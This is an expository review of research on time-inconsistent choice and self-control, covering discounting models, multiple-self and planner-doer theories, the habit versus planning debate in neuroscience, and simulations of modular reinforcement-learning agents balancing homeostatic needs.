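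Columbia University's *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, reports an experiment with thirsty people that fits this pattern. When they could have juice immediately or twice as much in five minutes, 60 percent took the smaller amount. When both options were delayed by another twenty minutes, only 30 percent did. Random changes of taste would not explain this shift, because they should push people in both directions.

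However, these figures compare people's choices at two delays, not their plans with what they later did. Inferring that people would break their plans requires assuming that in twenty minutes they will feel about "now or in five minutes" as they feel about it today. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, call this assumption time invariance. It is plausible for thirst, but it matters for several of the arguments below.

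### A planner and many doers

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, a 1978 working paper that became a journal article in 1981, Shefrin and Thaler model a person as an organisation with one planner and a separate "doer" for each period. Today's doer controls today's spending and cares only about today's satisfaction. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers, but cannot spend or save anything directly. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend it at once.

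The planner can respond by imposing rules that narrow the doer's options, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what the doer enjoys, for instance through guilt. But guilt reduces the pleasure of everything the doer consumes, so the dieter would also enjoy her permitted biscuits less. The planner therefore adds guilt only until the loss to today's doer outweighs the gain to later ones.

An externally enforced rule works without guilt, but it doesn't accommodate legitimate exceptions well. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner. When the owner handles loans himself, he uses both a scoring formula and interviews, because the interviews improve his decisions. If he hires someone equally skilled who doesn't share the profits, he may do better to forbid interviews and require the formula.

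The planner-doer model makes sense of behaviour that otherwise looks foolish. For many years, Americans put money into Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid no interest, although ordinary savings accounts did. Many students turned down subsidised loans at 3 percent that they could have put in a savings account at a profit. Some college basketball players who had already signed professional contracts asked for a clause paying them a large bonus, such as $10,000, as soon as they graduated. In each case, the person gives up money or freedom in a way that would help a planner control a doer.

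The planner and the doer can disagree at the same moment, which does not happen in a simple change of preference, so the model can describe weakness of will. It also gives a reason to side with the earlier plan. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner, but always prefers meat by dinner time. Knowing this, he has no obvious reason to buy fish. He could precommit, which means restricting or penalising his later options so that he carries out the earlier plan, but this makes sense only if he regards the earlier preference as the right one. Someone who always orders too much when hungry does regard the earlier preference as right, and would gladly order in advance.

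But the model only assumes that the planner should have authority. If the dieter's resolutions are too severe, her afternoon preference may be wiser. Shefrin and Thaler also claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences, which leaves open whether any part of a person actually does the planning.

### A sequence of selves

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, does without a planner. He assumes that people multiply the value of rewards by these factors, depending on whether the reward comes now, next period, the period after, and so on:

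1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

The factor δ works as in exponential discounting, and β applies once to everything that isn't immediate. A person whose β is below 1 has present bias. This "beta-delta" formula approximates the hyperbola's steep early fall while keeping most of the convenient mathematics of exponential discounting.

The two formulas give different times for the switch. With the values Laibson uses to draw his curve, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the dieter would wait for the 100 even on day 10. If β were 0.4 instead, she would take the 50 on day 10, because the 100 would then be worth only 38.8 to her. On day 9, when both rewards are still in the future, she would prefer the 100, valuing it at 38.4 and the 50 at 19.8. She therefore changes her mind only when the smaller reward is immediate, whereas the hyperbolic discounter has changed hers by the day before.

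Laibson models a person as a series of selves, one for each period, who play a game. Each self decides how much to spend in her own period based on what she predicts later selves will do. She cannot control their choices, but she can change their options by moving money into an asset that takes one period to turn back into cash. The next self can start the withdrawal, but only the self after her can spend the money.

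In Laibson's model, credit that gives people faster access to their savings can leave every self worse off, because it removes a way to bind later selves, whereas in standard theory an extra option never harms someone who chooses well. As evidence that people value restrictions on their later selves, Laibson points out that American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, and that over two thirds of this was illiquid. This is weak evidence, because most of the illiquid assets were pensions, homes, land and durable goods, and people have other reasons to own a house or take a tax break.

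Each self of Laibson's consumer does what she thinks best, so the consumer can break her plans without being weak-willed. She also predicts her later choices correctly. A person with the same β who expected to keep her resolutions would see no reason to pay the shopkeeper to refuse her, so an observer looking only for precommitment would not detect her present bias.

### Bargaining with one's later selves

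One packet of biscuits makes almost no difference to the dieter's weight, so if she judges each packet on its own, she may buy one every day for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how each choice in a series can seem to serve a person's concerns well even though the series as a whole does not.

Ainslie proposes that people resist temptation by treating today's choice as a test case for similar choices later. Suppose that every day for 30 days the dieter can have 50 immediately or 100 three days later, and that she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Taken alone, today's choice is between discounted values of 50 and 25, so she gives in. If she expects the next 29 choices to go the same way as today's, she is choosing between totals of about 200 and 225, so she waits. The total for waiting is higher because most of the later choices are far enough away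 that she values the larger reward more. Adding the choices together would not change an exponential discounter's decision, because the ratio between the two discounted values is the same for every pair.

The dieter's choice today is evidence about her later choices, even if it doesn't cause them. If she buys biscuits today, she has less reason to believe that she will resist tomorrow, and the less she believes it, the less she expects to gain by resisting now. Ainslie likens her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better over time if they cooperate. A personal rule, such as "no biscuits on weekdays", defines which of her choices count as cooperation. With such a rule, she risks losing the value of the whole plan when she buys a single packet.

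She could decide that today is an exception and that the rule starts tomorrow, but she knows she will be able to say the same tomorrow. An exception for her birthday may last, because she can't make it come more often, but an exception for hard days probably won't. Shefrin and Thaler add that if she is right that one lapse endangers her later restraint, then restraint must become easier with practice and the habit of restraint must be easy to break.

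In *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (2012), Ainslie argues that this process needs neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. He also argues that beta-delta discounting is inadequate for modelling it, because the hyperbola's relatively high values at long delays motivate people to keep such bargains. But the arithmetic of adding choices together does not favour the hyperbola. Under beta-delta discounting with β at 0.4 and δ at 0.99, counting just tomorrow's choice along with today's is enough to make waiting worth more, by 77 to 70. Ainslie acknowledges a larger difficulty, which is that a person's incentives do not determine a unique preference, since so much depends on what she expects of herself. Two dieters with the same discount curve and the same shop could behave differently because only one believes she will succeed. This may well be realistic, but it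 makes the theory hard to refute.

In *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie argues that personal rules can create problems of their own. A choice can come to matter more as a precedent than for its own sake, as when a dieter refuses cake at her daughter's wedding. A lapse also does more damage under a rule than without one, because she may take it as evidence that she can't resist sweets and stop trying. This gives her a motive not to notice lapses, and to decide that biscuits eaten standing up don't count. Because she needs to know whether she has kept her rule, she may choose one that is easy to check, such as weighing every meal, over one that would be better for her health. In the worst cases, people become compulsive and can't relax a rule that they no longer have any reason to keep.

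### Consistent parts and an inconsistent whole

Both multiple-self models so far put some impatience into the selves. A person can also be time inconsistent even when each of her parts is a consistent exponential discounter. Suppose she has a patient part with a discount factor of 0.9 per period and an impatient part with a factor of 0.5, and she chooses by averaging their valuations with equal weight.

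| | 100 at the earlier date | 120 one period later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient part, earlier date is now | 100 | 108 |
| Impatient part, earlier date is now | 100 | 60 |
| Average, earlier date is now | 100 | 84 |
| Average, earlier date is ten periods away | 17.5 | 18.9 |

The patient part always prefers the 120 and the impatient part always prefers the 100. Yet the average favours the 100 when it is available now and the 120 when both are ten periods off. At that distance the impatient part values the 100 at only about 0.1, so it barely affects the average, which follows the patient part's preference. As the rewards get closer, the impatient part values them more, and the average switches to the 100 once that reward is two periods away.

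With more parts, the average can match Ainslie's curve. Jackson and Yariv (2011) point out in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward A at delay D is A/(1 + D), which is the hyperbolic formula with k equal to 1. They also warn that a researcher who averages many people's choices may find present bias even if each person is consistent. Evidence about a divided mind therefore has to come from following individuals over time.

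Jackson and Yariv prove a much more general result about exponential discounters who have different discount factors and share a stream of consumption. Any method of combining their preferences into one must be time inconsistent if it respects unanimity, ranking one stream above another whenever everyone does, and doesn't simply follow one member. If the method is a weighted sum, the inconsistency is always present bias. Majority voting is no better, because it produces cycles unless the available streams are severely restricted.

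They apply the result to motives within one person as well as to households and committees. When they asked laboratory participants to choose on behalf of other people who differed in patience, three quarters of the participants showed present bias and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent. This shows that people readily average other people's preferences in a way that creates inconsistency, but not that they average their own competing motives.

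Millner and Heal object that the theorem assumes time invariance, meaning that the parts are combined in the same way at every date. Without that requirement, a weighted sum can be time consistent if each part's weight shrinks over time in line with its own discount factor. In the example, the two parts would start with equal weight, but after ten periods the patient part would have 99.7 percent of the total, so the weighted sum would still favour the 120, as planned. The objection is mathematically correct, and a couple dividing an inheritance might want to honour an agreement to shift the weights in this way. It is less helpful for the dieter, because her impatient part would have to lose influence as the weeks passed, however close the next packet of biscuits was. If biscuits tempt her as much in March as they did in January, fixed weights describe her better.

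### How large is present bias?

Researchers long measured discounting mostly by offering people a choice between money sooner and more money later. Money is a poor test of temptation, since someone who receives $20 today need not spend it today, and someone who has to wait can often draw on savings. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) therefore compared choices about money with choices about work. Participants divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between an earlier and a later date, once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The researchers could then compare each person's plan with her later choice.

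The estimates of β were about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for work, where 1 means no present bias. Participants with more present bias about work were more likely to want a binding commitment to their earlier choices.

A β of 0.89 implies a weaker bias towards immediate rewards than everyday talk of temptation might suggest. Ignoring ordinary discounting, a person with this β would give up a larger, later reward for an immediate one only if the later reward were less than about 12 percent better. The dieter who chooses 50 now over 100 later would need a β of roughly 0.5 or less. Either biscuits tempt people far more than putting off dull work does, or many broken resolutions involve options that were already close in value. A minority could also have severe problems even if the average bias is small.

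Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles in which participants divided a budget between an earlier and a later date at varying rates of exchange, much as participants in tests of revealed preference divide money between accounts. People were present-biased on average, but results varied a great deal between studies, and the type of reward explained more of this variation than anything else. They also found modest evidence that researchers selectively report results that show present bias. Correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

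Some of the disagreement about money may arise because studies differ in what they count as "now". *How Soon is Now* describes a laboratory experiment with 494 people in Kenya, some of whom received same-day payments straight after the session and others at the close of the business day. Estimates of β were close to 0.9 when payment was immediate, but there was no clear present bias when people had to wait a few hours. This fits Laibson's sharp division between now and later, although a steep enough hyperbolic discount curve could produce much the same result.

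Present bias may also depend on whether a choice is certain to take effect. Experimenters often ask many questions and then carry out only one answer, chosen at random, so participants know that any given choice will probably have no effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers allocate about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then when the work was imminent, and included one decision that was certain to take effect. Present bias was far greater for that decision. If other experiments confirm this, the usual designs have underestimated the temptations people face in a shop, where a decision to buy does take effect.

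### Explanations without a second self

A delayed reward may never arrive, since the shop might close or the other person might break a promise. If the risk is a known and constant chance per day, a person who cares only about the expected reward should discount exponentially. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows that she should discount differently if she doesn't know how large the risk is. Suppose her beliefs about the daily risk follow an exponential distribution with average k, so that small risks seem likelier to her than large ones. The chance that a reward survives a delay of D is then 1/(1 + kD), which is the hyperbolic formula again. The calculation is the same as averaging over parts with different discount factors, but here she averages over possible levels of risk.

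Sozou's account could explain why thirsty people choose differently when the juice is twenty minutes away. But it doesn't by itself explain a broken plan, because the person also learns about the risk while waiting. If both rewards are still on offer on day 8, the daily risk is probably low. With k at 1, she should by then have lowered her average estimate of the risk from 1 to 1/9. The 50 is now worth 40.9 to her and the 100 is worth 64.3, the same ratio as on day 0. On day 10 she compares 50 with 78.6 and still waits. She would switch only if she ignored what she had learned, or if the risk started afresh each day.

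Other kinds of news can make a consistent person change course. Suppose the dieter prefers the 100 because it has a good chance of coming early, on day 5. If day 5 passes without it, she may reasonably settle for the 50. She could have planned this switch on day 0, and she would not have paid anyone to prevent it, but an observer who didn't know about the early date would think she had given in.

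In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show how hard it is to rule out such explanations. If the dieter orders an apple for Friday but often picks biscuits when the day comes, she may have learned that she was hungrier than she expected. When people's preferences have a single peak, meaning that options get worse the further they are from a favourite, her choices prove time inconsistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Researchers rarely observe a reversal that happens every time.

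The same doubt applies to the work experiment, since someone who does less than she planned may have discovered how boring the tasks were. Strack and Taubinsky find that researchers can address this doubt better when they can measure people's preferences in money. If news alone changes the dieter's mind, the amount she would pay in advance for Friday's biscuits should match the average amount she is willing to pay on Fridays. A gap that persisted over many Fridays would be much harder to explain by news.

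New information also can't easily explain why people want to restrict their own later choices, because a person who expects to learn something useful should want to stay free to act on it. So the link between present bias and asking for commitment in the work experiment is some of the better evidence for a real conflict. Some participants may still have asked for commitment because they thought the researchers would approve.

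People also break plans in which delay plays little part. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, used brokerage records and experiments to compare the risks people planned to take with those they took. People planned to continue after gains and stop after losses, but they cashed in their gains early and kept gambling to recover their losses. More of them accepted a risk when they could commit themselves to their original strategy. A steeper discount curve doesn't explain why a loss should make someone keep going. Perhaps people fail to imagine, when they plan, how a loss will feel. The dieter who throws out the packet after a calm evening may make the same mistake, if she goes back to the shop because of a bad day at work and not because the biscuits are close.

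## Does the brain contain systems that compete for control?

The dieter may also buy biscuits without having changed her mind. If she has stopped at the same shop after work for years, she may reach the till before she has thought about what she is doing. Many neuroscientists explain lapses like this by proposing that several brain systems control behaviour, and that these systems learn in different ways and can favour different actions. Unlike Shefrin and Thaler's model of a planner and doers, this explanation is a claim about brain mechanisms, which researchers can test with brain scans, recordings from neurons and studies of brain injuries.

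### Planning, habit and inborn responses

Planning uses a model of the world, meaning knowledge of what leads to what. If the dieter hears that her usual street is closed, she can work out another way home without first walking to the barrier. Researchers call this model-based control.

Habit, or model-free control, relies on what past actions have earned. In the usual account, the brain stores a value for each action and corrects it after each outcome:

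new value = old value + α · (reward − old value)

The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the stored value. Suppose turning into the shop has a stored value of 10 and α is 0.2. If biscuits suddenly stop giving the dieter any pleasure, the value falls to 8 after one visit, 6.4 after two and 5.1 after three. If she chose by planning, she would stop going as soon as she knew about the change, but the habit fades only over several disappointing visits.

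Psychologists use this difference to tell habit from planning. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. When these rats got the lever back, they pressed it less, even though pressing had never made them ill. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. Researchers have had trouble producing this effect of long training in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

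The third kind of control is Pavlovian. An animal can learn which cues predict food or danger, but its responses to them, such as approaching or freezing, are inborn. In a 1986 experiment, Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food cup that retreated twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them when they walked away. The chicks kept chasing the cup. Planning would have solved the problem, and so would habit, since only walking away led to food. The smell of a bakery may draw the dieter to the door in much the same way, even when she doesn't intend to buy anything.

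These categories are not clear-cut. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, describes a mismatch between two definitions of habit. Experimenters define a habit as a response that forms through repetition in the same setting, regardless of the outcome, but a learner that follows the formula above keeps responding to reward. Some methods also fall between habit and planning. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compares simulated learners in a maze with movable barriers. The habit learner often got stuck near a barrier across its old route, while the planner generally found better routes but had to explore extensively after each change. Rats and people moved most like a learner that remembers which places tend to follow which but does not search through possible routes.

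### The two-step task

The two-step task is the best-known attempt to separate planning from habit in people. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 adults play 201 rounds of it in a brain scanner.

In each round, the participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a green screen 70 percent of the time and a pink screen otherwise, while B has the opposite odds. Each screen offers two more symbols, and each of these four has its own chance of paying out. Those chances drift between 25 and 75 percent, so participants have to keep learning. The 70/30 odds never change. Participants know this in advance, but not which symbol usually leads to which screen.

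Unusual rounds are the most informative because habit and planning then favour different choices. Suppose a participant picks A, which usually leads to green, but lands on pink and wins. Habit strengthens A because a win followed it, while planning favours B because pink now looks more promising and B leads there more often. If the win raises her estimate for pink from 0.5 to 0.6, while green stays at 0.5, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57.

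| What happened in the last round | Habit favours | Planning favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual screen, win | Repeating the choice | Repeating the choice |
| Usual screen, no win | Switching | Switching |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeating the choice | Switching |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switching | Repeating the choice |

The group's choices showed signs of both habit and planning. Participants were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as habit predicts, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. Fourteen of the 17 participants showed a clear habit effect, ten showed a clear planning effect, and seven showed both. The best-fitting model calculated a habit value and a planning value for each symbol and took a weighted average, with a median weight of 61 percent on habit and 39 percent on planning. In this model,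 the two values are combined before the person chooses, so neither system takes over from the other.

In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine, fitted a mixture of habit and planning. This was surprising because researchers had long linked activity there to the prediction errors of the habit learner, which would not depend on the 70/30 odds. Participants whose choices showed more planning also had more planning in the signal, though with 17 people that correlation is tentative. A scanner measures blood oxygen, which reflects many kinds of neural activity besides dopamine.

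Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may train habit, since a habit learner could store a planner's recommendations and later follow them without new planning. For example, the dieter's route past the shop may have begun as a plan for buying milk. *Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment* proposes another form of cooperation, in which people use their model of the task after an uncertain event to work out what probably happened, and the habit system then credits the right cause. The two systems may still be separable, since animals can lose one to brain damage and keep the other. But if planning trains habit, "competition" describes only part of how they interact.

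### Planning with the wrong model

Someone who only plans, but misunderstands the task, can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. Suppose she thinks unusual screens are flukes and learns less from them. After a usual screen, she repeats her choice 80 percent of the time if she won and 50 percent if she lost. After an unusual screen, she repeats it 60 percent of the time if she won and 70 percent if she lost. If we give the two kinds of round equal weight, she repeats 70 percent of winning choices and 60 percent of losing ones. Researchers would read this gap as a sign of habit.

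Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, used simulations to show that such mistaken planners can look like hybrids. They also explained the task more fully to participants. An early poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes versions with magic carpets and spaceships, in which a story gave a reason for the unusual journeys. With the fuller explanation, participants mostly planned, and habit had little or no influence.

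The opposite mistake is also possible. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), by the same researchers, shows that small changes to the task's design can make a pure habit learner produce the pattern that usually counts as planning.

Later results support the view that instructions matter, but they don't rule out habit. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant*, tested people before and after explaining how a variant of the task worked. At first, a win directly reinforced the choice before it, and only a minority learned to plan from experience. Planning increased sharply after the explanation. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found that people's hand movements could reveal knowledge of a task's structure that they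 didn't use in their choices. One reason may be that planning isn't worth the effort. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original two-step task offered little extra money for planning.

The original finding is therefore weak evidence for a separate habit system in people, because confusion about the task could have produced much of the pattern. But people who can plan for an hour when well instructed may still act from habit on a walk home they have made a thousand times. The task's measure of planning also does not simply track loss of control in daily life. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, participants again used a mix of planning and habit, but the balance between the two was not associated with the severity of their alcohol use disorder.

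Planning and habit may not fit the common division of thinking into two general types, one slow and deliberate, the other fast and automatic. That division assumes that an unconscious process will also be unintentional, efficient and hard to control. *The Mythical Number Two* (David Melnikoff and John Bargh, 2018) argues that nobody has shown that these features go together, and that many processes have some of them but not others. A practised typist means to type each word but finds the keys with little effort or awareness. The dieter's detour may likewise be both effortless and intentional, so calling it automatic would not tell us whether she could have stopped. The brain may still contain distinct learning systems, but researchers have to establish each feature of a system separately.

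### How the brain settles on one action

A person has only one body, so the brain must select between competing actions, whatever their source. In *The basal ganglia* (1999), Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, make this selection. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire steadily, which holds back the areas that start movements. Strong input in favour of an action quiets the neurons that restrain it, while other pathways maintain or increase the restraint on competing actions. Dopamine changes how easily an input has this effect.

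Researchers often describe these inputs as bids. The comparison is partly accurate, because the brain can prepare several actions at once and the inputs vary in strength. In 2005, Paul Cisek and John Kalaska recorded from the premotor cortex of monkeys that knew two possible targets but not yet which one they would have to reach for. Neurons for both directions were active until a cue showed which target was the right one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes a related model in which possible sequences of actions compete until one is carried out.

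The basal ganglia model lacks other features of an auction. Its inputs have no budget, and a winning input doesn't pay anything. A human bidder may offer less than an item is worth to her because she expects the others to drop out, but the model works without any input that predicts what the others will do. It therefore doesn't support Sotala's stronger idea that subagents have beliefs, although it doesn't rule it out. Some researchers have inferred from split-brain patients that a part of a brain can have its own point of view, but that is a separate question.

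The simplest account, in which a "go" pathway starts movement and a "stop" pathway prevents it, is also incomplete. When Guohong Cui and colleagues recorded from both pathways in mice in 2013, both became active as the animals began to move. The pathways could still be selecting actions, if starting one action requires holding back others, but the result makes it harder to interpret activity in either pathway as a signal for or against moving.

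### Does the brain use one scale of value?

If the brain measured the appeal of every option on the same scale, it could choose between a biscuit and a bus ticket as easily as between two biscuits. In *The root of all value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the brain has such a scale. They combined data from 13 brain-imaging studies that used various kinds of reward. The more participants valued an option, the more active part of their ventromedial prefrontal cortex consistently was. This region is in the lower middle of the front of the brain.

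Recordings from single neurons add to the case. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of different juices. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, fired according to the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues showed that electrically stimulating this area can shift monkeys' choices, so the activity there isn't simply a by-product of choosing.

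Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued the opposite in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). Attention, effort and many other things rise and fall with value, so brain activity that correlates with value may really reflect one of them. More fundamentally, a brain could learn which action to take without calculating what each option is worth. After enough choices between apples and biscuits, the dieter might become more likely to take the apple when offered both, without storing a number for either. An observer could still fit a utility function to her choices.

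These accounts predict different choices when familiar options appear in new combinations. A person with stable values could compare any two options immediately, whereas tendencies learned for one pair needn't transfer to another. In a 2015 experiment, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues taught people about symbols in fixed pairs and then mixed the pairs. When the worse symbol from one pair sometimes won money and the better symbol from another sometimes lost it, people did not reliably prefer the one that won. This counts against values on a fixed common scale, but the brain could still have learned values relative to each pair.

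Another weakness of the imaging evidence is that one point in a scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so separate groups for food and money could lie side by side and look like a single signal. The monkey recordings avoid this problem, but they come from animals trained for a long time on a few options that differ mainly in type and amount. They make a common scale plausible for that kind of choice, but give much weaker support for one when a person chooses between eating a biscuit and keeping a promise to their doctor.

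Recent work finds that dopamine signals are much more varied than the classic theory claimed. In that theory, dopamine neurons broadcast one reward prediction error to much of the brain, which once seemed to offer independent support for a single scale. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry prediction errors about particular features of a situation, and that several independent pathways carry reward signals from the body to the dopamine system.

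This variety doesn't have to mean that the brain has several goals. In *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* (2024), Rachel Lee and colleagues propose a model that divides one overall prediction error among neurons. If a full shelf raises the reward the dieter expects by 3 and a long queue lowers it by 2, different neurons could carry the +3 and the −2, and the total would still be +1. Separate signals from the body would be better evidence of separate drives, if the brain kept them separate when learning and choosing.

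### Are there separate systems for now and later?

Brain imaging also seemed to offer a direct test of whether temptation comes from a separate system. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned people while they chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. Several dopamine-rich areas, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Areas on the sides of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex responded whatever the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. The researchers linked the first group to β in Laibson's beta-delta formula and the second to δ.

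But immediate rewards are usually worth more to people, so an area that tracked the value of any reward would also respond more strongly to them. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007). They offered people $20 now or a larger amount after a delay of up to six months, and estimated from each person's choices how quickly delayed money lost value for them. Activity in the ventral striatum fell with delay about as steeply as the person's valuations did. It should have fallen more steeply if the area belonged to an impatient system. In a 2010 experiment, they also found that activity in the disputed areas did not depend on whether an immediate reward was on offer.

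Kable and Glimcher's account is stronger, at least for money, because it explains the original result and makes a more precise prediction, which held. This doesn't show that the whole brain acts as a single system. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left side of the prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. Something outside the valuation signal therefore seems to affect whether people act on it. This resembles weakness of will more than a contest between two valuations.

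The brain might also discount future rewards at many rates at once. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites an imaging study in which different circuits between the cortex and the basal ganglia appeared to predict reward over different time spans. If the brain averaged these predictions, it could become time inconsistent, as Jackson and Yariv describe for groups.

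### Why might evolution favour parts?

The brain may contain competing systems partly because of how it evolved. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* speculates that evolution first gave animals instincts and later added a module for planning towards abstract goals. At first, the planner would have done worse than instinct at most tasks, so animals that usually followed their instincts would have had an advantage. On this account, a dieter's weak will is left over from an arrangement that once made sense. This is plausible, but evidence that planning evolved later would not by itself show how the brain divides control between planning and instinct today.

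Different methods also suit different conditions. Planning adapts quickly to new information but takes time and effort, and errors compound over long chains of reasoning. Habit is quick and takes little effort but adapts slowly. Daw's group had earlier proposed that the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain at the moment. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust the balance between the two, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide it.

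Dividing a problem by goal can save even more effort. Suppose a walker has to follow a path, avoid obstacles and collect objects, and each task has 10 possible situations. A single learner that treats every combination as different must handle 1,000 situations (10 × 10 × 10), while three separate learners handle 30 between them. In one standard planning method, the work in each round of calculation grows with the square of the number of situations, so the single learner would need a million units of work per round and the three separate learners 300 in total.

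Zhang and colleagues used this kind of division to model 25 people walking through a virtual room. They gave each task its own reward and discount factor, and added the resulting values to predict each step. The value of heading for an object was r·γᵈ, where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and d the remaining distance, so a walker could calculate it on the spot. The model predicted people's paths accurately, and a simulated walker could reproduce complicated routes through new arrangements of objects. This shows that adding the values of separate goals can describe ordinary movement well, but not that the brain contains a module for each goal, because the researchers chose the three tasks and told participants which ones to prioritise.

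### One learner for each need

A body has to keep its temperature, water, salt and energy within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether it is better to manage such needs with one learner or several.

Their simulated agent lived on a grid with four resources, such as food or water, each most plentiful in a different place. It had an internal level for each resource. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target, or set point, of 5. It fell by 0.004 per step and rose by the amount of the matching resource at the agent's new location. The agent could see the nine squares around it and its own internal levels, and it moved one square at a time. It had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

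In one version, a single neural network learned from a reward that combined all four needs. If dᵢ is the distance of level i from its set point, the agent's total drive was

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

and its reward at each step was the amount by which D fell. In the other version, four smaller networks saw the same information, but each received a reward only when its own level moved closer to the set point. The drive for a single need was just dᵢ². The two versions had about the same total number of adjustable parameters.

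The four networks had to share one body. Each network estimated the long-term value of every possible move for its own need. The agent added the four estimates for each move and chose the highest total, apart from occasional random moves. With two needs and invented numbers, the method works like this:

| Move | Value for food | Value for water | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 8 | 1 | 9 |
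| South | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| East | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The agent goes east, although neither network ranks that move highest. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the networks as competing when the agent selects an action, but this rule can also produce a compromise between them.

A learning agent usually has to make many random moves at first, or it may settle for a poor routine. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this exploratory phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with longer exploration, while the four learners did equally well whatever its length. Even with almost no random exploration, the four learners matched or beat the best single learner. The proposed explanation is that different needs take the agent to different places. When hunger has the strongest influence, for example, the agent goes to the food area, and the water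 network also learns about that area.

The researchers tested how the agents coped with change by fixing one internal level at 20 halfway through the run, far above anything the agents had experienced. The single-learner agent's other three levels drifted from their set points and did not clearly recover, while the four-learner agent kept its other levels steady.

This contrast is weaker evidence about parts than it appears, because the two versions differed in their rewards as well as their architecture. Suppose one need is 3 below its set point, the others are satisfied, and the agent eats enough to reduce the gap to 2. In the single-learner version, the drive D falls from 9 to 4, giving a reward of 5. If another level is stuck 15 above its set point, D falls from about 225.18 to 225.04, so the same meal gives a reward of only 0.14. The stuck level leaves the other needs with almost no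 effect on the reward. In the four-learner version, the meal gives a reward of 5 in both cases. A single learner rewarded with the sum of the four separate rewards would not have had this problem, although the unfamiliar reading of 20 might still have led it to choose badly.

The benefit may also come from having several learners, whether or not their goals differ. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes methods in which several value functions learn the same task from different samples of experience. This can help an agent adapt while keeping what it has learned. Comparing the four-learner agent with four learners that all had the same combined reward would help distinguish the two explanations.

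A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various simulated environments, and finds that the modular agents also coped better as the number of conflicting needs grew. It attributes their robustness to the exploration that comes from having several needs and to more efficient representation of what they learned, and suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

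These simulations show that separate learners can be useful, but they don't show that human brains have them. In the 2022 experiment, all four needs had the same set point and starting level, and eating never used up a resource. Both versions also discounted so steeply that a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of its value, which leaves little room for conflict between immediate and later rewards. The agent added its networks' estimates together, treating one unit of food value as equal to one unit of water value, so it still used a common scale, but for actions rather than rewards.

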